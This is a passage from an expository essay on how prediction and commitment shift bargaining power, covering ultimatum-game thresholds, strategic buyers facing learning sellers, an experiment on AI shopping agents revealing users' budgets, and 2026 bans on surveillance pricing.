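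The leader may also commit to a mixed strategy, which chooses between moves at random with fixed probabilities. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) shows what the leader can gain from this, using a game with the payoffs below (leader's payoff first).

| | Follower goes left | Follower goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader goes up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader goes down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, the leader goes up, because up gives the leader 1 more than down whatever the follower does. The follower knows this and goes left, so the leader gets 1. If the leader first commits to going down, the follower does better by going right, and the leader gets 2. The commitment has to be binding, because a leader who merely says "down" would still gain by going up, and the follower would expect that and go left.

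The leader can do better still by going up 49% of the time and down 51% of the time. The follower then averages 0.49 from going left, which yields 1 whenever the leader goes up, and 0.51 from going right, which yields 1 whenever the leader goes down. So the follower goes right, and the leader averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the probabilities approach an even split, the leader's average approaches 2.5 and the follower's approaches 0.5. The follower got 1 when both moved at once, so part of the leader's gain comes from leaving the follower worse off.

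This works only if the follower sees the probabilities but not the move they produce. Suppose the leader tosses a coin to choose between up and down, and the follower sees how it lands before moving. If the leader plays up, the follower goes left and the leader gets 1. If the leader plays down, the follower goes right and the leader gets 2. The leader averages 1.5, which is worse than the 2 it would get by committing to down. The leader may therefore do much better against a predictor who knows only its policy than against one who also knows what it will do this time.

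*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that with this kind of leadership, the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as in a Nash equilibrium of the game where both players move at the same time. They are also at least as high as in a correlated equilibrium of that game, where a mediator privately advises each player and neither gains by ignoring the advice.

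A leader that commits to a strategy can get at least as much as in its favourite Nash equilibrium, provided that the follower breaks any ties in the leader's favour. It can commit to its strategy from that equilibrium, and the follower's part is still a best reply. The leader might also do better by committing to a different strategy.

Ties complicate the result, because a follower with several equally good replies might choose one that is bad for the leader. The usual definition of the leader's best outcome, restated in *Pure or Unstable* (2026), assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Without this assumption, the leader's equilibrium payoffs can cover a range. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) restates von Stengel and Zamir's result that the bottom of this range is no lower than the leader's worst Nash payoff and the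 top is no lower than the best. The ultimatum game is an extreme example, since the responder's Nash payoffs run from 0 to 100. A responder who leads by fixing a visible threshold gets 100 if the proposer breaks ties generously, and can guarantee 99 by giving up 1 unit.

Since 2007, computer scientists have helped security forces plan airport protection, port patrols and the assignment of air marshals by calculating the best mixed strategy to commit to. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, explains the usual justification. The defender has to act every day, while an attacker can watch for weeks before acting. The attacker learns how often guards cover each target but not where they will be tomorrow. This lets the defender build a reputation for a pattern that would make no sense if nobody could see it.

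But the defender gains this advantage only from the part of a strategy that the other side can observe. In an example with four possible moves, Conitzer calculates that a player gets a payoff of 2 without commitment, 6 by committing to the best single move and 6.5 by committing to the best mix. If the opponent can tell only which pair of moves the player is choosing from, the player can get at most 3.5, because the opponent expects the player to secretly choose the move with the higher payoff within each pair. A bargainer has the same problem when the other side can see only part of their promises, even if they intend to keep them all.

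### Matching pennies

Being predicted is clearly a disadvantage in some games. In matching pennies, you and a predictor each choose heads or tails. If the coins match, you pay the predictor 1 unit, and if they differ, the predictor pays you 1.

| | Predictor chooses heads | Predictor chooses tails |
|---|---|---|
| You choose heads | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| You choose tails | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

If the predictor wins by matching your choice of heads or tails, a predictor who foresees that choice wins every time. You lose even if you know about the prediction or commit to a choice. If you commit to heads, the predictor chooses heads too, just as an opponent in rock-paper-scissors would choose paper if you announced "rock".

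You can avoid this loss by choosing at random with equal probabilities, as long as the predictor cannot foresee the result. Whatever the predictor does, the coins then match half the time, and you break even on average. You would also break even on average in the game's only equilibrium if neither player could foresee anything, so you lose nothing when the predictor knows your policy. With any other mix, you lose on average. For example, if you choose heads 60% of the time, the predictor always chooses heads, and you lose an average of 0.2 units per round. If the predictor can foresee the result of an even coin toss, you lose every round again.

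Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, so one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Conitzer notes that in any two-player zero-sum game, committing to the best mixed strategy neither helps nor hurts. This follows from John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. Even if your opponent knows your mix, you can guarantee yourself what you would get in equilibrium if they didn't, but no more. So at best, a player in such a game loses nothing by being predictable.

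The ultimatum game isn't zero-sum, because if you refuse the offer, you and the proposer both get none of the 100 units. The proposer will give up some units to avoid that, just as the other driver in Chicken will swerve to avoid a crash. No outcome of matching pennies is bad for both players, so you have nothing to threaten the predictor with. A responder who had to accept every offer would also have no threat, and the proposer could keep all 100 units.

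## Which conditions decide between the two results?

In both results, the proposer finds out the responder's threshold and offers exactly that. The extraction result is a calculation of what the proposer gains by learning the threshold, assuming it is fixed. If we instead take the proposer's behaviour as fixed and calculate which threshold the responder should choose, we get the commitment result. Both calculations are correct, so which one applies depends on the bargain.

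### What a high threshold needs

A high threshold can help only people who are able to change their threshold. Someone who accepts small offers out of habit will lose to a predictor as long as the habit lasts. But thresholds may rise without anyone planning it if people copy those who do well in bargaining.

Which side leads also depends on how quickly each side adjusts. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) considers organizations that use an algorithm to make decisions about people, who gradually change their behaviour in response. An organization that revises its algorithm faster than people adapt becomes the follower, while one that revises it more slowly becomes the leader. By the same reasoning, a proposer who immediately matches every new threshold lets responders lead, even if none of them has formally committed to one.

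As in Chicken, responders who choose their thresholds need to know that they are being predicted and that the proposer will act on the prediction. Brams and Kilgour add that the predicted player needs to know how often the predictor is right, but not what the prediction is.

The commitment must also come early enough to affect the prediction. Suppose a proposer predicts on Monday the lowest offer you will accept and makes you a final offer of 10. If you sign a bet on Tuesday that binds you to refuse anything under 90, you just lose the 10. The bet would help only if the proposer could predict on Monday that you would sign it.

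Many real commitments rule out some moves without settling on one. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022) studies leaders who make such commitments. In a class of simple cases, the leader does at least as well as if both sides moved at once, and at most as well as with full commitment. These bounds don't hold for every kind of commitment, and the paper concludes that the exact form of a commitment matters more than having one.

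Finally, the predictor has to respond to what it learns. Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, examines a game in which two players each demand a share of 100 points. They get what they demanded if the demands add up to 100 or less, and otherwise get nothing. If the second player always sees the first player's demand, the first can demand 99 and leave the second with 1. But if the second player can openly refuse to look, the two in effect move at the same time, and Poulsen predicts an even split. If the first player cannot tell whether the second has looked, the second does better to look, and the first again takes nearly everything.

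Poulsen had 254 people in Copenhagen play versions of this game for 15 rounds. They learned to refuse the information when refusing was visible, but much more slowly than they learned to accept it in the other versions. Poulsen suggests that people start out believing that information is always good, which is true of most everyday decisions. A predictor who refuses to look also makes a commitment, and a later section considers what happens when both sides can commit.

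### A proposer who can read some thresholds

Suppose the responder chooses a binding threshold, and the proposer then reads it with probability *q*. If the reading succeeds, the proposer offers exactly the threshold, up to 99. Otherwise, the proposer knows the reading failed and offers 40, which is close to the average offer in experiments.

A threshold of 40 gets the responder 40 whether or not the proposer reads it. A lower threshold can only do worse, because a proposer who reads it will offer less. A threshold above 40 succeeds only if the proposer reads it, so the best choice above 40 is 99, which earns 99*q* on average, where *q* is the probability that the proposer reads the threshold. That is more than 40 when *q* exceeds 40/99, or about 0.40.

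| Chance that the proposer reads the threshold | Responder's average with threshold 1 | With threshold 40 | With threshold 99 | Deals that fail with threshold 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 32.2 | 40 | 19.8 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 24.4 | 40 | 39.6 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 20.5 | 40 | 49.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 4.9 | 40 | 89.1 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 99 | 0% |

Both results appear in the row for 0.9. A responder who doesn't know about the prediction has no reason to avoid a threshold of 1, since every threshold up to 40 earns the same amount if nobody can predict it. With a threshold of 1, the responder gets 4.9 on average and the proposer keeps 95.1. A responder who knows about the prediction chooses 99 and gets 89.1 on average, while the proposer keeps 0.9. The other 10 units are lost because a tenth of the deals fail.

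The waste is much greater when the proposer is only fairly good at reading thresholds. If *q* is 0.41, choosing 99 raises the responder's average from 40 to 40.6, but 59% of deals fail and the proposer's average falls from 60 to 0.41. Together, the two sides would do better without prediction. In practice, a responder might want better odds before giving up a certain 40 for such a small gain. Proposers might also be too proud to match a very high threshold. If they will not go above 50, the highest useful threshold is 50, and it beats a threshold of 40 only if *q* is above 0.8.

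### When uninformed offers change too

A proposer who cannot read each responder's threshold may still know which thresholds are common. If every responder has a threshold of 99, an offer of 40 always fails, so the proposer does better by offering 99 and keeping 1. Responders then get 99 whether or not anyone can read their thresholds, and no deals fail.

This adjustment could take a long time, because a proposer who offers 99 keeps only 1. If some responders have a threshold of 99 and the rest have a threshold of 40, uninformed proposers do better by offering 40 until more than 59 out of 60 responders have the high threshold. If the high threshold were 60 instead, they would switch to offering 60 once more than a third of responders had it. So an extreme threshold may be best for one responder facing a good predictor, but a moderate one does more to raise the offers everybody gets.

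Proposers' ability to read thresholds also limits how low a common threshold can be. Suppose all responders have the same threshold and uninformed proposers offer exactly that amount. A responder who switches to 99 will earn 99*q* on average, so nobody wants to switch as long as the common threshold is at least 99*q*. If proposers cannot read thresholds, any division can last. If they read them successfully 30% of the time, responders must get at least 30, and if they succeed 90% of the time, at least 90.

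Akdeniz and van Veelen found a similar pattern in computer simulations where individuals don't reason about their choices. Each inherits a threshold, an offer to make when it cannot see the other's threshold, and a limit on the thresholds it will match when it can. Individuals who earn more have more offspring. As the chance of seeing thresholds rises, average thresholds and uninformed offers both rise. When thresholds are always visible, the outcome is the mirror image of the one with no visibility, and responders have the advantage. Above a visibility of about 80%, uninformed offers sometimes fall below the average threshold, because proposers make them so rarely that bad ones barely reduce their earnings.

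### Misreading a threshold without knowing it

The proposer has a harder task if it gets a reading every time but cannot tell which readings are wrong. Bagwell's *Commitment and observability in games* (1995) found that even slight errors of this kind can remove the advantage of moving first.

The game of up, down, left and right from the previous section shows why. The follower does best to answer up with left and down with right, so a leader who visibly commits to down gets 2. Suppose the follower's readings of the leader's move are wrong 1% of the time, and the follower is certain that the leader will go down. If it reads "up", it will assume the reading is wrong and go right anyway. But then the leader can go up and get 3, so the follower should not have been certain. If the follower is instead certain that the leader will go up, it always goes left. The leader can then do no better than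 go up and get 1, the same as if the follower could not see its move.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. In the example, suppose the leader goes down 99% of the time and up 1%. A reading of "up" is then equally likely to be right or wrong, so the follower cannot dismiss it. If the follower goes left after about half of these readings, neither player can gain by changing strategy, and the leader averages 1.99. However, Oechssler and Schlag (2001) studied many ways players might learn or evolve in such a game and found that almost all allow the outcome in which the leader has no advantage.

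Even a small cost of observing the leader's move can also destroy the value of commitment. A follower who is sure what the leader will do won't pay to check, and the leader then has no reason to keep a costly commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) showed that in many standard games the players then earn exactly what they would if the leader's move were hidden. The value of commitment returns if the players are less than perfectly rational. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) found an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment when the follower can choose how much to spend on observing the move more precisely.

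These arguments apply only partly to the ultimatum game. The leader in Bagwell's argument is tempted to abandon its commitment, but a responder with a threshold of 99 who expects an offer of 99 has no such temptation. So a threshold of 99 and an offer of 99 can remain an equilibrium even if the proposer sometimes misreads the threshold, but so can a threshold of 1 and an offer of 1. A proposer who is certain that everyone accepts 1 will treat a reading of 99 as a mistake and offer 1, so a responder who really has that threshold will get nothing.

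The proposer doesn't have to be certain for this to happen, but it must be surer when the responder demands more. Suppose one responder in 20 has a high threshold, the others accept 1, and readings of "high" or "low" are right 99% of the time. A "high" reading is then right about 84% of the time. If the high threshold is 99, the proposer should still offer 1, because this gains 99 units in the 16% of cases where the reading is wrong, or about 16 on average. Offering 99 would leave it only 1. If the high threshold is 60, the proposer does better to offer 60 and keep 40.

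### Information that helps one proposer and hurts them all

Poulsen's other 2007 paper on the subject, *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game*, looks at the long run by letting both sides evolve. Responders differ in their thresholds, and proposers differ in how they use what they can learn about those thresholds. Responders end up with a larger share when the information is more likely to be correct and costs less. Each proposer would like reliable, cheap information, but proposers as a group are eventually worse off when it is available.

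For example, suppose again that responders' thresholds are spread evenly from 10 to 50. Most proposers cannot read thresholds, so they offer 50 and keep 50. One proposer who learns to read them keeps 70 on average. That proposer deals with too few people to affect anyone's habits, so the extra 20 units look like pure profit.

As more proposers learn to read thresholds, responders who would accept less than 50 start getting less than 50. They do better by raising their thresholds to 50, which eliminates the profit from reading. Once more than about half of proposers can read thresholds, responders do better by choosing 99 than 50. Proposers who can read then keep 1 unit, and those who offer 50 get nothing. All proposers end up worse off than when nobody could read thresholds, although none could have gained by being the only one to give up reading.

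This also suggests why the price of information matters. If reading a threshold costs 5 units, proposers will stop paying once nearly all thresholds have reached 50, and responders will have no reason to raise them further. If reading is free, nothing discourages proposers from continuing to do it. *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game* (Poulsen and Tan, 2006) starts from the same prediction, that a proposer should take free information even though responders then get the largest share.

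Prediction harms proposers only if responders have time to adapt. If a responder meets a new kind of predictor once and never learns how it chose its offer, the proposer still profits from predicting the lowest offer the responder will accept.

### When the predictor's best reply is to fight

Committing to hold firm helps only if the predictor would rather give way than do anything else. Brams and Kilgour show how the benefit depends on the predictor's preferences as well as its accuracy. They calculate which move gives the predicted player the higher average payoff when the predictor is right with probability *p*, where *p* is more than one half.

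In Chicken, let *p* be the chance that the other driver correctly predicts your move, and use the rankings from 1 to 4 as payoffs. Swerving gets you 2 if the other driver foresees it and 3 if not, which averages 3 − *p*. Driving straight gets you 4 if the other driver foresees it and 1 if not, which averages 1 + 3*p*. Driving straight is therefore better on average if the predictor is right more than half the time. But a crash is usually much worse than the third-best outcome. If it is worth −20 to you instead of 1, driving straight is better only when the predictor is right more than 92% of the time.

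Brams and Kilgour apply their model to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The United States could blockade the island or bomb the missile sites, and the Soviet Union could withdraw the missiles or keep them there. Brams and Kilgour think the United States would have preferred an air strike to a blockade if the missiles had stayed, citing Robert Kennedy's statement that "if they did not remove those bases, we would remove them". Many writers have instead described the crisis as a game of Chicken, in which the United States would have preferred the blockade.

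With this change, the Soviet Union gets 3 from withdrawing if the United States foresees it, and 2 if the United States wrongly expects defiance and attacks. Keeping the missiles yields 1 if the United States foresees it and attacks, and 4 if it doesn't. Withdrawing is therefore better whenever the prediction is right more than half the time. Driving straight becomes the better move in Chicken at the same accuracy, but here prediction favours backing down because the predictor's best reply to defiance is to attack.

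This case is weak historical evidence for the model. Brams and Kilgour inferred the rankings from what people said during and after the crisis, and different rankings would change the results. President Kennedy also put the chance of war between a third and a half, which suggests he had little confidence in any prediction that the Soviets would withdraw.

How accurate the predictor must be depends on the game and on the sizes of the payoffs. In the three games that resemble Newcomb's problem, the predicted player should give up the move that is better whatever the predictor does only if the predictor is right more than three-quarters of the time. In one of the other games, raising the value of the predicted player's best outcome from 4 to 9 raises the required accuracy from 50% to 78%.

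An ultimatum proposer has no good alternative to meeting the responder's threshold, because it gets nothing if it offers less. If it could easily find another responder who would accept 40, its best reply to a threshold of 99 would be to walk away.

### When the responder can't judge the offer

All of these examples assume that the responder knows what an offer is worth. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026) study a proposer with a different advantage. It cannot read the responder's threshold, but it knows which policies are possible and what each would bring to both sides. It proposes one, and the responder either approves it or keeps the status quo. The responder can sometimes check what the proposal is worth, but the proposer doesn't know when.

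In the main example, each policy gives the proposer a random amount *x*, which averages 1, and gives the responder 2 − *x*. Keeping things as they are gives both sides zero. A policy picked at random benefits both sides 86% of the time, so the responder should approve it even without checking it. But a proposer with eight policies to choose from may pick one that is excellent for itself and bad for the responder.

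If the responder can check a quarter of proposals, the proposer offers something good for both sides 84% of the time. When it cannot check a proposal, the responder approves only about 17% of the time, because approving more would tempt the proposer to take advantage. About two-thirds of all proposals therefore fail. The proposer's freedom to use what it knows makes both sides worse off. The proposer averages 0.58 and the responder 0.10, while drawing a policy at random from the eight would give them 0.90 and 1.03.

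Ali and colleagues also consider a responder who can commit in advance to a rule for approving proposals. If only one policy is possible, the rule cannot influence what the proposer offers, so commitment doesn't help the responder. Commitment helps much more when the proposer has many policies to choose from. Without it, the responder's average payoff falls towards zero, because even proposals that benefit both sides leave the responder very little.

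The responder could instead commit to approving only proposals that it can check and that give it nearly the full 2 units. With enough policies to choose from, the proposer will almost certainly have one that qualifies, and it will do better proposing that than one the responder is bound to reject. The responder then gets almost 2 units a quarter of the time, or about 0.5 on average, and the proposer gets almost nothing. In other cases, the responder does better with a less demanding rule, because a proposer who gets a reasonable share from an honest proposal has less reason to gamble on a bad one. But any such rule depends on the responder being able to check at least some proposals. If it never could, the proposer would choose its own favourite policy every time.

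## Can buyers hold out against a seller who predicts them?

Shoppers seldom bind themselves to a price threshold, but many return to the same seller, who can use their past choices to predict what they will pay next. Even without a binding commitment, they have a reason to refuse a good price today if refusing brings a lower price later and the saving is worth more than the purchase they gave up.

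### Refusing now to pay less later

Suppose a seller offers the same service in two successive months, at no cost to itself. Buyers' valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 100, as in the earlier single-seller example, so the best single price is 50. Each buyer's valuation is the same in both months, and charging 50 both times earns the seller a total of 50 per potential buyer.

*Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication* (Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2025) studies a seller who remembers who bought. Naive buyers buy whenever the price is no higher than their valuation. If all buyers are naive, the seller does best to charge about 57 in the first month. In the second month, it charges 57 again to those who bought and 29 to those who refused. Its total rises from 50 to 57.

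A buyer who understands this can gain more by refusing to buy in the first month. Someone with a valuation of 70 gains 13 a month by buying both times, or 26 in total. If they refuse in the first month, they pay 29 in the second and gain 41. Refusing first is also better for everyone else with a valuation between 57 and 86. Economists call this strategic demand reduction.

If all buyers are this sophisticated, the seller has to change its prices. It now charges just 30 in the first month, yet only people with valuations above 60 buy. In the second month, it charges those buyers 60 and everyone else 30. Someone with a valuation of 50 turns down the first offer of 30 because buying would lead the seller to charge them 60 the next month. The table shows the average totals per potential buyer over both months.

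| Case | First price | Second price after buying | Second price after refusing | Seller's total | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller ignores what it learns | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| All buyers naive | 57 | 57 | 29 | 57 | 22 |
| All buyers sophisticated | 30 | 60 | 30 | 45 | 32.5 |

The seller would earn more from sophisticated buyers if it could commit to ignoring what it learns, but buyers wouldn't believe a promise to do so. Suppose it promised to charge 50 in both months, and everyone with a valuation above 50 bought in the first. The seller would then know that the remaining buyers had valuations below 50, and its best price for them would be 25. Someone with a valuation of 60 would foresee this and refuse the first offer, gaining 35 by buying only in the second month instead of 20 by buying in both at 50.

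### When some buyers are naive

In most real populations, only some buyers are sophisticated. In the two-month example, Patel and colleagues' formulas imply that learning from purchases earns the seller less than a fixed price of 50 once about 37% of buyers are sophisticated. The seller earns least, roughly 43.6 in total, when about 63% are sophisticated, compared with 45 when all of them are.

This is odd because a naive buyer brings in more money on average than a sophisticated one. But naive buyers also make other buyers' refusals more convincing. If everyone is sophisticated, a buyer who refuses to pay 30 reveals only that their valuation is below 60. If some buyers are naive, the refusal may come from someone whose valuation is below 30, so the seller is more inclined to cut the price. This gives sophisticated buyers more reason to refuse, and the seller has to lower its first price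 to get the same people to buy.

Naive buyers lose most from their naivety when nearly all buyers are naive. At the prices set in that case, a naive buyer with a valuation of 70 gains 26, while a rare sophisticated buyer with the same valuation gains 41. But a lone naive buyer among sophisticated ones does as well as they do. For example, a naive buyer with a valuation of 50 who pays 30 in the first month gains 20 and is priced out in the second, and a sophisticated buyer with the same valuation who waits also gains 20.

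The effect of naive buyers can reverse if the seller and buyer deal with each other indefinitely. Earlier models predicted that patient, sophisticated buyers would refuse any price above the lowest valuation a buyer might have, so the seller would charge that price forever and learn nothing. Patel and colleagues show that this outcome cannot last if some buyers are naive and the lowest valuation is zero, because the seller could always earn something from the naive buyers.

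They give an example in which valuations of 1, 10 and 20 are equally likely and each round counts for two-thirds as much as the one before. A seller who charges 1 forever earns 3 in total, while one who could commit to a fixed price of 10 or 20 would earn 20. In the equilibrium they describe, with very few naive buyers, the seller starts by charging 2. Among sophisticated buyers, only those with a valuation of 20 accept, and they pay 10 in every later round. Those with a valuation of 10 refuse because refusing leads the seller to charge them 1 from then on. The seller earns about 8.7, much more than it would by always charging 1 but less than half of what it could earn by committing to a price of 10 or 20.

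The same equilibrium exists even if there are no naive buyers, so the outcome depends partly on what buyers and sellers expect of each other. The outcome also depends on the seller being unable to commit, which may be less true of a large company than of a small trader, because a company with millions of customers can publish a pricing policy and risks losing their trust if it breaks that policy.

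### Sellers with many products

A shop with thousands of products may be able to predict what a whole basket is worth to you even if it can't predict what you would pay for any one item. Whitmeyer (2026) asks in *More Goods Means More Commitment* whether this advantage can make up for a seller's inability to commit.

Suppose each product is equally likely to be worth $1 or $3 to you, independently of the others. A hundred products are then worth $200 to you on average, and the total is rarely far from that. If the seller offers all of them together for $180, the package will be worth buying about 98% of the time. The seller earns about $1.77 per product, out of an average value of $2, without knowing which ones you like.

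However, you might refuse the package, hoping for a better offer. A seller who cannot commit to a price would rather lower it than sell nothing, so if you lose little by waiting, you can hold out for the lower price. With a single product, this drives the price down to about $1.

Whitmeyer proves that the seller's revenue depends on both the number of products and the loss from waiting. Let *K* be the number of products and δ the value today of a dollar received one round later, so 1 − δ is the fraction of a dollar's value lost by waiting one round. If *K*(1 − δ) grows without limit as products are added, revenue approaches $2 per product and the buyer keeps almost nothing. If (1 − δ)*e*^(*AK*) shrinks to zero, where *A* is a constant that depends on the valuations, revenue approaches $1 per product and the buyer keeps the other dollar.

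The seller wins in the first case because it can offer everything at a small discount that few buyers would refuse. The buyer wins in the second because someone who values every product at $3 can imitate someone who values them all at $1 while losing little. The condition for the buyer to win is much harder to meet, since the loss from waiting has to fall exponentially as the number of products rises, which makes a seller with many products harder to wait out than a seller with one.

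The seller also has to negotiate over all the products together. If it had to negotiate over each one separately, its revenue would fall to about $1 per product, even when a joint offer would take nearly everything the shopper would pay. Real valuations are correlated because rich people will pay more for most things, so adding products doesn't cancel out all the seller's uncertainty about what a particular shopper would pay.

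### Why one refusal rarely moves a price

In these models, the seller learns about you from your own choices. Many pricing systems instead learn from thousands of other people and set your price based on how similar customers behaved. Dubé and Misra calculated ZipRecruiter's prices this way, so no single customer could have changed them much.

Suppose 1,000 similar people value a product at 80 and the seller charges them 70. If they all refused to pay more than 40, the seller would eventually notice and charge 40, and each would gain 40 instead of 10. But if only one refuses, the seller's estimate of the share who will buy falls by only a tenth of a percentage point. That person gives up a gain of 10, and any price cut that results is tiny and mostly benefits the others. So each is better off buying, and the price stays at 70.

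Firmness is therefore much less useful against a system that predicts you from your group. Such a system may be right about you in nearly every case, but its prediction doesn't change when you change the most you are willing to pay. You can lower the price only by getting the seller to observe your own policy, changing the behaviour of the whole group, or convincing the seller that you belong to a different group.

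### Choosing a group and hiding data

Shoppers can sometimes choose how a seller classifies them. Steam, an online games shop, charges different prices in different regions, and some players use software that disguises their location to get the prices of poorer countries. *Strategy-proof Market Segmentation against Price Discrimination* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies what would happen if everyone could switch groups freely before the seller set a price for each group.

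Suppose 50 people value a product at $30 and another 50 value it at $10. The seller's best single price is $30, which earns $1,500 and leaves buyers with no gain. Now suppose all the $10 buyers and 25 of the $30 buyers join one group, and the remaining 25 join another. In the first group, the seller earns $750 either by charging $10 to all 75 people or by charging $30 to 25 of them. If it charges $10, the 25 buyers who value the product at $30 gain $20 each. The seller still earns $1,500 in total, and no buyer faces a higher price than before.

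The people paying $30 would like to join the group paying $10, but if one of them did, the seller would earn $780 from that group by charging $30 and only $760 by charging $10. The seller would then raise that group's price to $30, so the newcomer would gain nothing by moving. Since no one paying $30 has a reason to join, the price stays at $10.

Kuang and colleagues prove that in every stable grouping of this kind, the seller earns exactly what it would from the best single price, and no buyer is worse off than at that price. Buyers' total gain can range from what they get under a single price to the most any grouping could give them. These results assume that buyers can move between groups at no cost, that the seller cannot price individuals within a group, and that buyers know how their moves affect prices. If each buyer is too small to affect a price, buyers keep moving to any cheaper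 group, and the only stable outcome is the ordinary single price for everyone.

Buyers can also gain by revealing a little about themselves. Suppose valuations are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the seller charges 50. If people with valuations below 50 can prove that and nothing more, the seller will charge them 25, and half of them will buy. The price for everyone else stays at 50. But buyers who proved their exact valuations would gain nothing.

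Hiding data from the seller is a riskier way to hold out. *Learning From Social Interactions* (Lin, Duan and Huang, 2024) models a seller who can see how often two friends discuss a new product. In the model, people enjoy these conversations more if they feel the same way about the product. So if two friends talk often and one buys at a high price, the seller infers that the other would pay a high price too. Friends who value the product highly may keep quiet to avoid this.

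Lin and colleagues found that these buyers can end up worse off, because they give up conversations they would have enjoyed and the seller knows that some quiet friends are only pretending to have different tastes. The hiding reduces the seller's revenue only slightly, so the researchers advise sellers to be open about their use of social data.

### Shopping agents that give their users away

An AI shopping agent could help a buyer hold out, since it can follow an instruction without being tempted by the product. But the agent needs some information about its user, and Alavi and Nozari's headphones experiment suggests that a seller can infer much of that information.

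Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, played the shopper, the seller and the observer who estimated the shopper's maximum price. The shopper worked from six descriptions of consumers and had 60 conversations on behalf of each, with up to four exchanges per conversation. The seller sold five models of headphones, priced from $49.99 to $399.99. In another 360 conversations, the shopper had an exact budget and instructions to keep it secret. The table shows Alavi and Nozari's average estimates.

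| Intended maximum or actual budget | Estimate when the agent had a description | Estimate when it had a secret budget |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $222 |

The estimate rose by only 21 cents for each extra dollar in the secret budget, compared with a dollar when the agent had a description. The descriptions revealed so much because the agent shopped as the person described would. When shopping for a graduate student with little money, it questioned whether a $90 pair was worth $40 more than a $50 pair. For an audiophile, it asked about technical details and did not object to a price of $399.99. Alavi and Nozari call this role coherence. The agent broke no instruction, so telling it to be more discreet might not help.

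They also rewrote the descriptions without any words about money, such as "budget" or "afford". The estimates still rose by 85 cents per dollar, although the average for the graduate student went up to $142.

The estimates may have been accurate partly because the same model wrote and interpreted the shopper's lines, using the same stereotypes for both. Three descriptions, each meant to suggest a maximum of $300, produced average estimates of $290, $386 and $480. The seller in the experiment never used the estimates to set a price.

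Still, the comparison suggests that users who want to hide what they would pay should give their agent a budget rather than details about their lives. A budget can also act as a commitment, like Schelling's agent with no authority to pay more than $16,000. But the commitment can lower the price only if the agent reveals its limit to the seller.

Alavi and Nozari propose, but have not tested, three other defences. An intermediary could turn the user's description into a generic request, the agent could present a different character each time, or a service could pool many users so that sellers cannot link a conversation to a person. All three would make the agent's help less personal. A service that shopped for many people might also have bargaining power that they lack individually, because the seller would notice if one agent acted for all 1,000 buyers in the earlier example and refused to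 pay more than 40.

### Banning personalized prices

Buyers can also act together through the law. A ban on personalized prices works like a collective commitment to refuse them, and no individual shopper can weaken it by accepting one. Supporters of bans usually call personalized pricing "surveillance pricing".

Seattle's ban on surveillance pricing became law in October 2026, according to *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026). New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland already had similar bans. On 12 November, the New York City Council passed one by 44 votes to 5. The bill would let the city fine companies up to $1,000 per violation. Genuine discounts, such as loyalty programmes and student rates, would remain legal. In *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, published after the vote, the privacy group EPIC urges Mayor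 Zohran Mamdani to sign the bill. Mamdani has welcomed its passage.

New York's legislature passed its own ban in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by mid-November. State law already required companies to disclose algorithmic pricing. *FTC oversight hearing* (2026) counted more than 60 state bills pending in April that would ban personalized pricing or require companies to disclose it.

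The federal government has so far favoured disclosure. In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a draft policy on personalized pricing. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that the agency has no legal authority to ban the practice in all circumstances. Baker McKenzie's *FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026) explains that the draft applies where consumers reasonably expect that their data will not affect the price. Companies should then disclose that the price is personalized, what the personalization is based on and which types of data they use. DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026) reports that the commissioners approved the draft 2–0 and extended the deadline for comments to 25 September. The FTC appears not to have issued a final version by early December.

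Buyers who know that a seller is predicting them may shop elsewhere or refuse a first offer. But telling them doesn't help much if every shop uses similar predictions, or if the seller's model learns from so many people that one refusal makes no difference. Lin and colleagues also found that sellers lose little by being open, which is another reason to doubt that disclosure alone would lower prices.

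Supporters of a ban argue that shoppers have lost a long-standing protection. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that consumers used to be essentially anonymous when sellers set a price. The New York City Council cited a whistleblower who alleged that a ride-hailing app charged people more when their phone batteries were low, because they might have no other way home. If so, the app raised prices for people whose alternatives had just become worse.

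It is unclear how common surveillance pricing is. Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*, reports that Uber, Lyft, Target, Instacart and airlines have faced scrutiny over it and that many of the companies deny using it. In October, the FTC ordered nine companies to answer questions about how they use personal data to set prices and pay.

The main economic argument against a ban is that some people would pay more or stop buying. Most customers would have gained from personalized prices in the ZipRecruiter, Liftago and supermarket estimates, although those who lost would have lost more. In the example with valuations of $10 and $30, a ban would lead the seller to charge everybody $30, and half would buy nothing. Kuang and colleagues suggest letting consumers move between groups instead, but shoppers would need to understand prices much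 better than most do now.

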